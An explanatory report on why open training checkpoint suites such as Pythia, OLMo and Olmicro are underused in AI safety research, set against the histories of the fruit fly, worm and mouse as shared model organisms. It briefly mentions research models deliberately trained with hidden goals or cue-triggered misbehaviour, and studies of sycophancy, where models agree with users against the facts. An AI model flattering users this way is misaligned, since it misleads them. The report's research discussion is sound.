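# Why open training checkpoint suites are underused in AI safety research

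## What a checkpoint suite is, and what "underused" would mean

A checkpoint suite is a family of language models that a developer publishes along with copies saved at many points during training, usually with the training data and code too. The best known is Pythia, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released in 2023. The newest is Olmicro, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released on November 30, 2026. A suite lets outsiders study how a model's behavior developed during training, as well as how the finished model behaves. This is useful to AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because if a model flatters or deceives its users, they need to know when that behavior appeared and what produced it.

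Biologists around the world have long studied the same fruit fly and the same small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Because their laboratories share these animals, they can reuse, check and extend each other's results, which makes the research cumulative. Checkpoint suites seem able to do the same for AI safety. Whether they have done so depends partly on how researchers use them and partly on what "underused" means.

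### How training works, and what a checkpoint saves

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. It takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins with random weights. At each step a program feeds the model a batch of text and computes the loss: the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The program then shifts every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. With θₜ for the weights after step t, one step is

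θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ

where gₜ is a direction that the program works out from the batch and ηₜ, the learning rate, sets how far to move. This first and longest stage is pretraining. Developers then turn the pretrained "base" model into an assistant through post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows Ai2's OLMo 2 model through three such stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate sample answers; direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the odds of preferred answers over rejected ones; and a last stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify, as in arithmetic.

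A checkpoint is θₜ written to disk. Anyone who has it can run the model as it was at that moment and inspect its internals. To continue the training exactly, they also need the run's position in the data and the optimizer state, which is a set of running averages that the training program keeps about recent steps. On its *Olmicro* collection page, Ai2 promises this "full training state" with every checkpoint. A model's training record consists of its checkpoints, data, data order, code and logs.

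Final weights are the random starting point minus the sum of all those small shifts. Nobody can recover the separate shifts from their total, so the final weights cannot show when a behaviour arose. For example, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested whether a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model tells singular subjects from plural ones. At each of 32 checkpoints, it fitted a simple classifier, or probe, to the model's internal activity and checked which verb form the model favoured. By step 512 the probe was close to perfect, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The information was inside the model before its output used it. A researcher with only the finished model would find the probe and the output both doing well on these sentences, but could not tell which did so first.

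Other internal changes leave just as little trace in the final model. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) splits the internal activity of Pythia and GPT-2 models into "features", each of which responds to something recognisable in the text. Features for single tokens were there from the start, and features for broader concepts formed gradually. The directions that represent these features kept drifting well after a person could tell what the features stood for. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which is closer to safety, found that small models begin to learn grammatical gender agreement between roughly steps 100 and 1,000, and that they shift sharply towards male words on a bias test in the same interval.

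To work out which data a behaviour came from, researchers also need the rest of the training record. If the developer has published the data in order, a researcher who sees a behaviour appear between two checkpoints can look up what the model was trained on in between. For most of Pythia's training, that interval holds about 2.1 billion tokens, so this only narrows the search, and text that came just before a change need not have caused it. A stronger test is to resume training from the earlier checkpoint without the suspect text. Data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a behaviour, is a substitute that takes less compute but also requires the data.

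A mid-run checkpoint is a poor stand-in for a model trained to completion on the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models from complete training runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run, and the checkpoints did consistently worse. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and a mid-run checkpoint is saved before that happens. Developers also can't always recover a checkpoint they failed to save. Ai2 later reran the start of its OLMo 2 1B model's training to fill in the early steps, but the model card, *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, warns that the new checkpoints are not identical to those from the original run, because training on this hardware never repeats exactly.

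### Pythia's design

EleutherAI's model card *Pythia-70M* lists the eight sizes of the original Pythia models: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. EleutherAI trained 16 models, two at each size, one on the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of English text from 22 sources, and the other on a copy of the Pile with duplicates removed. Within each set of eight, it trained every model on the same data in the same order, for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, or just under 300 billion tokens.

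Each model comes with 154 checkpoints. The first is the random starting point, step 0, and the next ten are at doubling intervals, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. The other 143 come every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to the end. The closely spaced early checkpoints are useful because models change a great deal early in training. In the three Pythia sizes that *Learning to Read Out* examined, the layer that turns internal activity into word predictions reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, around one per cent of the way through training. A series saved only every 1,000 steps would have just one checkpoint in that window.

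The shared data order makes the 16 models useful for comparison. At step 20,000, the 70M and 12B models have read the same text, so a difference between them cannot come from the data. It may not come from size alone, however, because EleutherAI gave the smaller models higher learning rates, from 1.0 × 10⁻³ at 70M down to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 12B. Researchers can also study the effect of repeated text by comparing the versions trained with and without duplicates, although the same number of steps takes a model through the smaller, deduplicated dataset about one and a half times. To support such comparisons, EleutherAI retrained the whole suite after finding that an early release had used inconsistent batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, though the benchmark scores were no different.

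EleutherAI also published the prepared data files and a script that reconstructs the order in which the models were trained on them, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In November 2023, EleutherAI added two smaller models, of 14M and 31M parameters, at researchers' request.

The Pythia suite is three years old and now dated. *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2's announcement of the newer suite, points out that even the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, and handles at most 2,048 tokens of text at a time. EleutherAI never post-trained the models, so they don't help researchers study how a base model changes as it becomes a chatbot.

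### The main suites compared

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models by how much their developers share. Users can access a closed-weight model only through the company's interface. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Developers of an "open-source" model also release the training data and code. Because people use "open-source" loosely, this report uses "fully open model" for that last kind. Fully open releases usually include checkpoints too, and most of the suites below are fully open.

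| Suite | Sizes | Checkpoints and spacing | Data open? | Several seeds? | Stages with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B (14M and 31M added later) | 154 per model: step 0, doubling to 512, then every 1,000 | Yes | No | Pretraining |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 154 per run, about 7,000 new ones | Yes | Yes, 9 new runs per size | Pretraining |
| Stanford's GPT-2 runs | 124M, 355M | 600 per run, as little as 10 steps apart at the start | Yes | Yes, 5 per size | Pretraining |
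| BLOOM | 560M and 7.1B, among others | Few and far apart | In part | No | Pretraining |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | 360, numbered in sequence | Yes | No | Pretraining |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | For 7B, from step 150 to step 928,646; a handful before step 1,000, dense afterwards | Yes | No, but several data orders in mid-training | Pretraining, mid-training, post-training |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | For 7B, step 0, then from step 1,000 to step 1,413,814, plus two later stages | Yes | No | Pretraining, mid-training, long-context, post-training |
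| SmolLM3 | 3B | Every 40,000 steps, roughly 120 in pretraining | Yes | No | Pretraining, long-context, post-training |
| Olmicro | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | 1,707 in all, mostly every 1,000 steps | Yes | No | Pretraining, mid-training, long-context |

A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. Only two of these suites include such repeats. Van der Wal and colleagues trained five Pythia sizes nine more times each, stopping at 410M parameters because of the compute required. The older Stanford suite has ten runs across two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used all ten. Above 410M parameters, these suites have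 only one run per size.

Where checkpoints fall in training matters more to a researcher than how many there are. *Learning to Read Out* needed good coverage around step 1,000 and explains why it passed over nine suites. Olmo 3 has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000. Amber's files are labeled with index numbers instead of training steps. SmolLM3, from the company Hugging Face, has checkpoints about 94 billion tokens apart, roughly 45 times as much text as Pythia is trained on in its first 1,000 steps. BLOOM, a multilingual family from a large volunteer collaboration called BigScience, has a similar gap. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) started with BLOOM as the only recent multilingual family with public checkpoints, but then had to pretrain a small model to see the changes in finer detail.

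More suites can be used to answer a coarser question. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examined only the order in which skills appear, and about 20 checkpoints per model, spread over at most the first trillion tokens, were enough. It used OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Amber, Amber's code-heavy sibling Crystal, and Pythia, but excluded the Pythia models below 410M parameters because they performed too badly.

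The two Olmo families matter most to safety research because they include assistants, where many of the faults that worry safety researchers occur. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate downloads after each post-training stage for OLMo 2 models from 1B to 32B. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used six more checkpoints from within the 7B assistant's post-training, at steps 60 to 360. For Olmo 3, Ai2 trained three versions of one 7B base model: one that reasons at length, one for conversation, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning without sample answers to imitate. Researchers can therefore compare how different kinds of post-training change the same base model.

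Between pretraining and post-training, however, OLMo 2 has a shorter stage called mid-training, which Ai2 ran several times with the data in different orders. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the 7B and 13B base models are merged from several of these runs. No single chain of checkpoints therefore leads to either finished model, and the study had to use one run to represent the stage.

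Ai2 designed Olmicro to return to Pythia's approach with a current architecture. All Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, while Olmicro's pretraining scales with model size, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest. The ratio is 2,000 tokens per parameter, excluding the parameters that encode the vocabulary, according to *Olmicro*, Park's (2026) summary of the technical report on a Korean PyTorch forum. The extra training data makes the models far better for their size, but a comparison of two finished Olmicro models mixes the effect of size with the effect of more data. Park also notes that Ai2 brings the learning rate down to zero at the end of each stage and starts the next from the weights alone, so a researcher can begin a new mid-training experiment from any pretraining checkpoint. Ai2 reports reinforcement-learning results for Olmicro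 but released only the base models.

### Two meanings of "model organism"

In biology, a model organism is a species that a large community studies as a stand-in for other living things. Safety researchers use the phrase for a model that they deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden goal or a habit of misbehaving when it sees a certain cue, so that they can study the fault and test ways to detect it. Some language researchers, however, use the phrase in nearly its biological sense. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) calls the 14M Pythia model a suitable "model organism" for developing an experimental protocol, because it was the smallest and the easiest to run at all 154 checkpoints.

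In this report, "model organism" always means a species, and a model trained to have a fault is a "deliberately flawed model". Researchers know where the fault in a deliberately flawed model came from because they put it there. Any faults in a checkpoint suite arose in ordinary training, as they would in a commercial model, so researchers have to find out where they came from. The fly geneticist's position is closer to that of someone with a checkpoint suite, although fly geneticists also breed defects on purpose. A group could also well build its deliberately flawed models from Pythia or Olmo checkpoints.

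### Three things "underused" could mean

Calling a tool underused means that few people use it and that more use would be worthwhile. Researchers could have good reason to leave a suite of small models unused if its results don't hold for the large models that people worry about, or if each experiment takes more resources than its results justify. Low use can itself take at least three forms, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others.

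*Few safety researchers use the suites.* The way to test this claim is to look at studies that ask when a behaviour arose, which training stage or text produced it, or whether it could have been predicted, and find what share of them use the suites. A raw count of papers is less useful because plenty of safety work doesn't need a training record. For example, someone who wants to know whether a commercial chatbot will explain how to build a weapon has to test that chatbot. The claim is right if most of the relevant studies rely on models with undisclosed training, or train new models from scratch where an existing suite would have served. If most use Pythia, Olmo or something similar, it is wrong, however few studies there are. Neighbouring fields offer a second comparison. *Logic Before Language* (2026) credits Pythia and OLMo with opening up the study of how abilities and internal structure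 develop in pretraining, and cites several papers on both. If safety researchers asked similar questions but used the suites much less, that difference would need explaining. Olmicro was only days old at the start of December 2026, so how much it has been used is not yet evidence either way.

*They use the suites, but only the final weights.* On this view, safety researchers use Pythia and Olmo as convenient small models and ignore the checkpoints and training data that set them apart. Pythia's checkpoints are stored on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as separate versions with names like "step3000", and code that doesn't specify a version loads the finished model. A study's methods section or code will therefore normally show which it used, so the claim is fairly easy to check. It holds if most safety papers on these families neither load an earlier version nor search the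 training data, and fails if a large share do.

Some studies use only part of what a checkpoint suite offers, which a yes-or-no count would hide. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the facts, in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. For OLMo 2 7B, it compares the base model with the versions after SFT, after DPO and at the end of post-training. This shows how sycophancy changes between stages, which final weights alone could not. However, the study uses no checkpoints from within pretraining, so it cannot show whether sycophancy begins to develop there. A fair tally would count such studies separately, between those that load only a finished model and those that follow a behaviour through a stage, search the training data or resume training.

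*Their studies do not build on one another.* Safety researchers could use every checkpoint and still produce unconnected results. In that case, each paper would introduce its own prompts, tests and labels, nobody would rerun an earlier finding on another seed or suite, and papers would cite the suite's announcement but rarely each other. Evidence against this would include regular reuse of earlier probes and datasets, published corrections, or a later study that explained what an earlier one only observed.

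Research on language learning in models shows that later studies can reuse and extend a checkpoint suite. EleutherAI published Pythia with one run per size, and van der Wal and colleagues added nine more. *Start Making Sense(s)* could then use the extra runs to check whether its results depended on the seed. *Learning to Read Out* adapted a method from earlier checkpoint studies, trained small models on EleutherAI's published data to test one of its explanations, and released the new checkpoints.

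## Histories of the fly, the worm and the mouse

Biologists have reused and extended one another's work in this way on a far larger scale. Historians have used letters, newsletters and interviews to reconstruct how this practice developed, and they distinguish an animal's natural advantages from those that people had to build.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* entered laboratories around 1900, mostly as teaching material. It was plentiful in autumn, stayed active through the winter and cost almost nothing to replace when students killed it. According to Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, its popularity with students gave it a low status in research. Thomas Hunt Morgan, a zoologist at Columbia University, picked it to test the botanist Hugo de Vries's idea that intense selection could push a species into a period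 of rapid mutation, not to study genetics. He had no success for about two years. Then, between January and May 1910, he began to find mutants, flies with a visible inherited difference, the most famous of which had white eyes.

Kohler puts this down to the size of the experiments. Visible mutations turn up in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, so only someone who inspected a great many adults was likely to see one. At three per hundred thousand, inspecting 500 flies gives a 1.5 per cent chance of finding a mutant, and inspecting 100,000 gives a 95 per cent chance. Morgan's earlier fly projects had involved hundreds of animals at most, while some of his new ones used more than 100,000. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies too, but he saved time by counting only the pupae, so he never looked closely at the adults.

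In May 1912 two of Morgan's students, Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges, began to map the positions of genes on the fly's chromosomes. They relied on crossing over, in which paired chromosomes swap segments as eggs form. A swap is more likely to separate two genes that lie far apart than two neighbours. If r out of n offspring have a new combination of the two traits, the distance between nearby genes is roughly

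d = 100 × r / n

in map units. The chance error shrinks with the square root of n. For two genes 5 units apart, it is about 0.7 units with 1,000 flies and 0.2 with 10,000.

Many biologists distrusted genes and thought mapping them was a narrow pursuit. Morgan's students needed precise numbers to win them over, so they bred flies in huge quantities. Larger experiments turned up more mutants, and mapping each one took more crosses, which turned up still more mutants. Kohler compares this to a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns.

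Before using maps, Morgan grouped mutants by the organ affected and wrote a formula for each, listing the factors present or absent. A new mutant could force him to revise all the formulas, whereas on a map it filled one more position and made the earlier work more useful. The fly group's results accumulated partly because the group recorded them on maps.

Wild flies were poor material for precise work. Flies from different places gave different results, and so did similar flies kept at different temperatures or on different food. If other laboratories could not reproduce Columbia's distances, critics could say that mapping worked only at Columbia. The group tried correction factors, which failed, while standard food, bottles and breeding procedures helped more. Finally, over about ten years, Bridges bred out hidden lethal genes and other sources of trouble, and combined chromosomes from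 many stocks (populations that share a line of descent and breed true) until crosses gave clean results. The group made this "standard fly" while mapping, because they needed it for the map.

### How the fly group shared

Kohler borrows the term "moral economy" for a community's unwritten rules about who may use the tools, who gets credit and who chooses the problems. In Morgan's laboratory everyone used the same stocks and joined in one another's projects. Sturtevant later wondered "how any work at all got done with the amount of talking", in a recollection quoted by the genetics blog Genes to Genomes. Since nobody could say who had thought of something first, the group gave credit to whoever first made an idea work in an experiment. This suited steady workers such as Bridges and Sturtevant. Hermann Muller, who had ideas quickly but liked experiments that took years, came to believe that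 Morgan had invented the rule to deny him the credit he deserved.

Outsiders could also get stocks for free, including new mutants that the group had not yet published. Kohler works out what the group expected in return from the letters sent with the flies. Anyone who received stocks had to send some back if asked, and had to tell the donor which experiments they were planning. Tools belonged to the whole community, although it was good manners to ask before using a special stock that had taken someone years of work. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier forgot to ask, people wondered whether to trust him with more. Research problems were also open to all. When Curt Stern asked the group to leave him one that both sides had started on, Sturtevant replied sharply that nobody held a copyright on it. Kohler knows of no serious abuse of the system. Through the letters, both sides also learned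 what was happening in other laboratories well before anything appeared in print.

The group lost little by sharing its mutants, because it had more than it could study. In 1911 and 1912 Morgan was so far behind that he sent stocks to biology teachers at small colleges, who did part of the work in return for a doctorate. He wrote to his patron that the fly was "like the air we breathe". Sharing also helped the group, because a method that worked in many laboratories was harder to dismiss, and students could take up fly genetics knowing they would still have the tools after they left.

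As the field grew, letters between acquaintances were no longer enough. Leonelli and Ankeny, in *Re-Thinking Organisms*, trace the fly newsletter to Bridges, who was in charge of labelling the mutants and circulated his naming system informally. The newsletter became the *Drosophila Information Service* in 1934, and it printed early results, addresses and lists of which laboratory held which stocks. Reciprocity had until then depended on courtesy, but now a laboratory could receive the newsletter only if it allowed its own stock list to be printed there.

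Some laboratories grew into stock centres, institutions that keep, check and distribute strains. Biologists still cannot reliably freeze and revive flies, so someone has to move every stock to fresh food about every two weeks. The largest centre, at Bloomington, Indiana, does this for more than 70,000 stocks. Its staff also run test crosses when a customer suspects a stock is mislabelled, since most mutants look alike and a fly with the wrong label is useless. They regularly discard stocks that few people order, because each one takes labour to maintain.

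### The worm

By the early 1960s Sydney Brenner, one of the founders of molecular biology, was deliberately looking for an animal simple enough to show how genes control development and the nervous system (Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues, 2025, *From nematode to Nobel*). He settled on *C. elegans*, a transparent worm with a simpler anatomy and a faster life cycle than the fly. In 1963 he proposed to identify every cell in it, trace where each came from and then search for mutants that developed differently. His founding paper, an inventory of mutants, appeared in 1974.

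The people who joined Brenner in Cambridge, and others who took up the worm after them, spent years describing the whole animal. John Sulston watched cells divide in living worms and, with colleagues, traced every cell's descent from the fertilised egg to the adult. The hermaphrodite forms 1,090 body cells, of which 959 remain in the adult. Other researchers charted the connections between all 302 of its neurons. Sulston, Bob Waterston and colleagues mapped the genome, freely sharing cloned DNA and mapping data as they went, and the worm became the first animal with a complete genome sequence. Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, point out that the British laboratory's funding did not require prompt papers, so researchers could take on very large projects and share results informally in the meantime.

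Later research on the 131 cells that disappear used these descriptions. Sulston found the first relevant mutant, in *nuc-1*, a gene whose product breaks down the DNA of dying cells. Edward Hedgecock then found two genes, *ced-1* and *ced-2*, that neighbouring cells need in order to engulf the dead ones; in worms without them, the corpses stay visible. Robert Horvitz, who had worked in Cambridge before moving to MIT, and Ellis searched *ced-1* worms for further mutations that left no visible corpses, because in some of those worms the cells would have survived. This search and related ones uncovered the core genes of cell death. One of them, *ced-9*, prevents it and resembles a human gene, *BCL2*, whose overactivity causes a type of lymphoma. Doctors now treat certain blood cancers with drugs that block proteins of the BCL2 family.

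Each step relied on a strain or a description from an earlier one. A comparable series on a checkpoint suite might begin with a study that finds the interval of training in which a model starts to flatter its users. A second group would retrain the model from a checkpoint just before that interval, leaving out some of the training text, and a third would test a detection method on the altered model.

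Worm researchers built their institutions earlier in their field's history than fly researchers had. Bob Edgar founded the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, a newsletter for unpublished results, in 1975. Ambros and colleagues date the opening of the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, a stock centre, to 1979. It filled 15 requests in its first year and now fills about 30,000 a year from more than 27,000 strains, with four full-time and two part-time staff. So few people can manage this because worms, unlike flies, survive freezing. Some have revived after more than 40 years in liquid nitrogen. The staff check each new strain, remove contaminants and store copies in two buildings, with another set in Colorado.

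The centre also handled requests for strains that laboratories would otherwise have had to answer themselves. Horvitz's laboratory has deposited 917 strains, which other researchers have requested more than 40,830 times, or about 45 times per strain. Ambros and colleagues, who include members of the centre's staff, chose four Nobel Prize stories to argue for continued funding. Their figures are good evidence of heavy use, but weaker evidence of how worm research would have gone without the centre.

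By the 1990s the newsletters could no longer keep up with thousands of laboratories, and the databases FlyBase, WormBase and Mouse Genome Informatics took over. Leonelli and Ankeny describe teams of usually five to ten curators, most of them trained as biologists, who collect results from papers, file them under standard names and link them to the strains that produced them. The curators of the fly, mouse and yeast databases also created the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what gene products do, and WormBase's curators joined in 2001. A biologist who studies a human disease can now look up a gene, find its counterpart in the worm and order a mutant without knowing anyone in the field. More than 4,100 laboratories have obtained strains from the worm centre in the past ten years, and only a little over 1,600 of them are registered worm laboratories.

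### The mouse

Clarence Cook Little took up mouse genetics in the early twentieth century to study cancer and other human diseases. He and other breeders developed inbred strains by mating brothers with sisters for twenty generations or more, until all the animals in a strain were nearly identical genetically. If two mice of the same strain respond differently to a treatment, their genes are unlikely to be the cause. Little's circle started the Mouse Club newsletter in 1922, with news of mutant stocks and breeding experiments. In 1929 Little founded the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, which has supplied standard strains to other laboratories since the 1930s.

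From there the mouse's history differs from the fly's. Mouse researchers have bought many of their animals for nearly a century. According to Ankeny and Leonelli, individual laboratories and institutions still hold much of the stock, and researchers use an online portal to locate strains. Companies and universities that have invested heavily in mouse research, often to develop drugs, restrict data sharing. Mouse researchers have a good database but no single community, and some say the lack of a central stock centre has slowed their work.

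Even so, the mouse is probably the most widely used animal in research on human disease. Thousands of laboratories can evidently adopt a standard animal without the fly group's habits of exchange, if a supplier will sell them reliable copies, but they do not necessarily combine their results. Ankeny and Leonelli find that mouse researchers treat the animal more as a tool for particular problems and make less effort to join findings from genetics, physiology and behaviour into an account of the whole mouse. A checkpoint suite could likewise have many downloads while its users ignored one another's results.

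### Scope and target

Biologists experiment on many species that never became shared tools in this sense. In *What's so special about model organisms?* (2011), the philosophers Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish model organisms from other experimental organisms by their representational scope and representational target. The scope is how widely researchers project results from a species onto other living things. The target is the phenomenon, or set of phenomena, that they use the species to study.

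In Ankeny and Leonelli's account, a model organism has both a broad target (what researchers use it to study) and a broad scope (the range of organisms to which they hope to apply the results), because researchers want to understand the whole organism and then compare it with others. Researchers use the worm to study development, nerves, ageing and cell death, and they hope the results will hold for animals in general, including humans. In early research on breathing, the frog's scope extended to mammals, but its target was only respiration. A turtle that biologists keep to study how shells form has a narrow target, and its scope may not go beyond turtles.

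These communities differ socially as well as in their aims. Biologists who work on pigeons meet other specialists in behaviour or neurobiology, and have no annual conference on pigeons. Worm researchers have their own meetings, and their community expects them to deposit strains, send data to the database and sometimes help to curate it. In return, they rely on what everyone else has contributed.

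Biologists usually began by hoping that findings from a model organism would apply broadly. On the Big Biology podcast episode *Life in the lab*, Ankeny called such breadth "a promissory claim". Long before they could compare genomes, biologists assumed that evolution had preserved basic processes across species. The assumption rested on common descent, and it often held, as it did for cell death, even though many fly and worm genes differ considerably from their mammalian counterparts. Language models have no common ancestor in that sense. They have similar designs, a similar training objective and overlapping training text from the internet, and only experiments can show how far these similarities let findings carry over from one model to another.

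Pythia's target is also narrow for safety purposes because it covers only pretraining, which makes Pythia more like the frog than the worm. The Olmo families have a broader target because they include assistants.

In 2011 Ankeny and Leonelli thought that model organisms were probably unique to biology, because they doubted that anyone could study the development, evolution or genes of a non-living thing, even metaphorically. Their 2020 book leaves open whether other kinds of model could have the same combination of scope and target. Checkpoint suites are an awkward case for the earlier view because, although they have no genes, they let researchers follow how a model develops during training, and do so more closely than most embryologists can follow an embryo.

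### Six conditions, tried on a checkpoint suite

Ankeny and Leonelli use "repertoire" for the combination of suitable material, techniques, habits, institutions and money around a model organism that later groups can copy. They think its parts depend on one another. For example, researchers could not have kept up free exchange for long without support for the stock centres. Six of these parts recur in the histories, though some are weak in the case of the mouse.

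| Condition | In the animals | In a checkpoint suite | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard material | Bridges's standard fly, frozen worm strains, inbred mice | Met: all copies of a checkpoint are the same | A strain has many individuals; most suites have one training run per model size |
| Fast, cheap experiments | A fly generation takes about ten days | Met for testing small models, less so for retraining them | A researcher can restart a model from any full checkpoint, but cannot return an animal to an earlier age |
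| Exchange before publication | Letters with stocks, newsletters; weaker for the mouse | Met for the files themselves | A download tells nobody what the user plans or has found |
| Curated databases | FlyBase, WormBase, Mouse Genome Informatics | Model cards describe the files | Someone would still have to collect later findings about each checkpoint |
| Credit for sharing | Patchy: courtesy, reputation, access to others' stocks | Citations of the suite | Citing the suite credits its developer, not users who add tests or data |
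| A common first project | The fly's gene map, the worm's cell lineage; looser for the mouse | Not needed before use | Biologists made their standard animal through the project; a suite arrives finished |

The largest difference between flies and checkpoints is that anyone can copy a checkpoint exactly, at almost no cost. A fly stock dies out unless someone feeds it, and its genes can change even when it is well kept. Fly biologists therefore needed stock keepers, and eventually institutions, to have the same animals from one year to the next. Checkpoint users have never needed either, because anyone can download the same files from Hugging Face that EleutherAI's own staff can.

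Besides keeping animals alive, stock centres and exchange networks helped laboratories learn what the others were doing. A geneticist who wanted a mutant had to write to someone, explain the experiment and expect a request in return. Downloading Pythia is far more efficient, but it requires no contact with anybody, so two groups can run the same experiment on the same checkpoint without knowing it. The *Drosophila Information Service* could also withhold its news from laboratories that would not list their stocks. The publisher of an open checkpoint has no such leverage, because anyone can download the file.

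The worm is a useful comparison because its frozen strains are closer to files. After freezing made the worms easy to keep, the centre's staff still had to check what arrived, catalogue it, decide what was worth keeping and connect it to the database. Free copying doesn't remove any of this work for a checkpoint suite, or for the probes, prompts and altered models that its users produce.

One drawback of exact copies is that researchers can't compare them to see which effects are general. Flies of one strain are still separate individuals, and geneticists commonly work on several strains. Ankeny and Leonelli describe a model organism as a family of similar specimens that researchers compare for this purpose. Two groups that use Pythia 6.9B, however, are studying the same individual. If that training run was peculiar by chance, both groups will find the same peculiarity, and their agreement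 will look like a successful replication. The extra training runs by van der Wal and colleagues let researchers check for this, but only in the smaller models.

In Kohler's account, Morgan's group gave fly stocks away because its experiments kept producing more new mutants and new problems than its members could work through. Checkpoint files are more abundant than flies, but copying one produces nothing new to study. The closest equivalent is whatever a study leaves for others to use, such as the extra checkpoints that *Learning to Read Out* released. If most studies leave little that other people want, a suite's users will have few reasons to deal with one another, however open the files are.

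A shared project would give them such a reason. Many people could contribute pieces to the fly map and the worm's cell lineage, and each new piece made the older ones more valuable. A checkpoint project could work the same way. It could, for example, chart when particular behaviours appear in each model of a suite, using agreed tests so that results from different groups fit together. Individual papers already report when single behaviours appear. To combine these results, researchers would have to agree on what counts as an appearance, much as geneticists had to agree on names and units.

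Credit is the condition that biologists met least well. The fly group's rule rewarded finished experiments but not good suggestions, which is why Muller resented it. Before Andrew Fire and Craig Mello published their 1998 discovery that double-stranded RNA can silence genes, worm groups in fifteen cities had spent years trading strains and unpublished observations. Ambros and colleagues say the discovery could not have happened without that exchange, but the Nobel Prize went to Fire and Mello alone. Biologists have since tried to reward smaller contributions. The open-access journal microPublication gives researchers a citable, peer-reviewed paper for a finding that might otherwise have gone unpublished, and passes the result on to the databases. Checkpoint researchers could use something similar for a failed replication or a single measurement at a new model size.

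### Failed candidates and neglected species

These histories are mostly about species that succeeded. Historians who study only those species will find standard strains and generous founders, but they cannot tell whether the species that failed had them too. Kohler briefly mentions some failures, including flatworms, grasshoppers, fungus gnats and the small crustacean *Gammarus*, which Julian Huxley hoped would become a British counterpart to the fly. Ankeny and Leonelli briefly discuss the chicken and the frog *Xenopus*, which embryologists had long used but which did less well than their supporters had hoped. They attribute this to complicated genetics and a lack of suitable molecular tools.

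The chicken and the frog suggest that a species can have devoted users and still fall short as a model organism if its biology makes the key experiments too hard. They do not show what happens to a convenient animal whose researchers refuse to share. To judge how much sharing mattered, a historian would want to know how freely researchers exchanged *Gammarus* or fungus gnats, but Kohler's essay only mentions these animals by name.

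Some biologists have objected since the 1990s that the success of a few favoured species crowds out the rest, and that grant reviewers expect applicants to justify working on anything else. The hosts of Big Biology complain that mice are poor stand-ins for people because their digestion is different, their metabolism is much faster, and most of their tumours start in a different tissue layer from ours. They also point to discoveries from species outside the usual list, such as the fluorescent jellyfish protein that biologists now use to make cells glow. Standardisation also removes the variation and natural surroundings that an ecologist would want to study.

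Ankeny answered on the same programme that the dominance of model organisms is "quite overblown", citing counts of papers and funding that show other species have kept their place. But she and Leonelli also report that *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that became the standard laboratory plant, was a keyword in 43 per cent of all plant science publications in 2006. These findings are compatible, since a field may concentrate heavily on one species while work on others continues. Paper counts are also a weak test of the deeper worry, because nobody can count the questions that researchers dropped when their species went out of fashion.

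The risk applies to checkpoint suites as well. If safety researchers all settled on one, they would learn a great deal about its design and data, but might mistake its quirks for facts about language models in general. They would also be drawn to study faults that small models happen to show. Biologists usually address this problem by comparing species. To do the same, AI researchers would need several suites and tests that work on all of them.

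### What the histories show about causes

The order of events in a good case history can rule out some explanations. Fly researchers were exchanging stocks before the mapping project began in 1912. Their newsletter, the *Drosophila Information Service*, got its name in 1934, and the FlyBase database came in the 1990s. Neither the newsletter nor the database can have caused the fly's early success, though both may have kept the field together once it had grown. Similarly, Horvitz's group had found the worm's main cell-death genes before WormBase existed. The conditions present from the start were a tractable animal, early work on standard strains, a large common project and a small group of people who knew one another.

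Morgan wrote in letters at the time that he had more flies than he could handle and that this made generosity easy, which supports Kohler's argument better than an explanation devised afterwards would. But Kohler thinks abundance was not enough by itself, and that the fly strengthened values its users held before they worked with it. American biologists of the period already admired mutual aid, partly because so many of them taught at small colleges without research facilities, and Morgan spent every summer at a marine laboratory in Woods Hole that encouraged it. By the same reasoning, an open checkpoint suite might have little effect on a field whose members are used to working alone.

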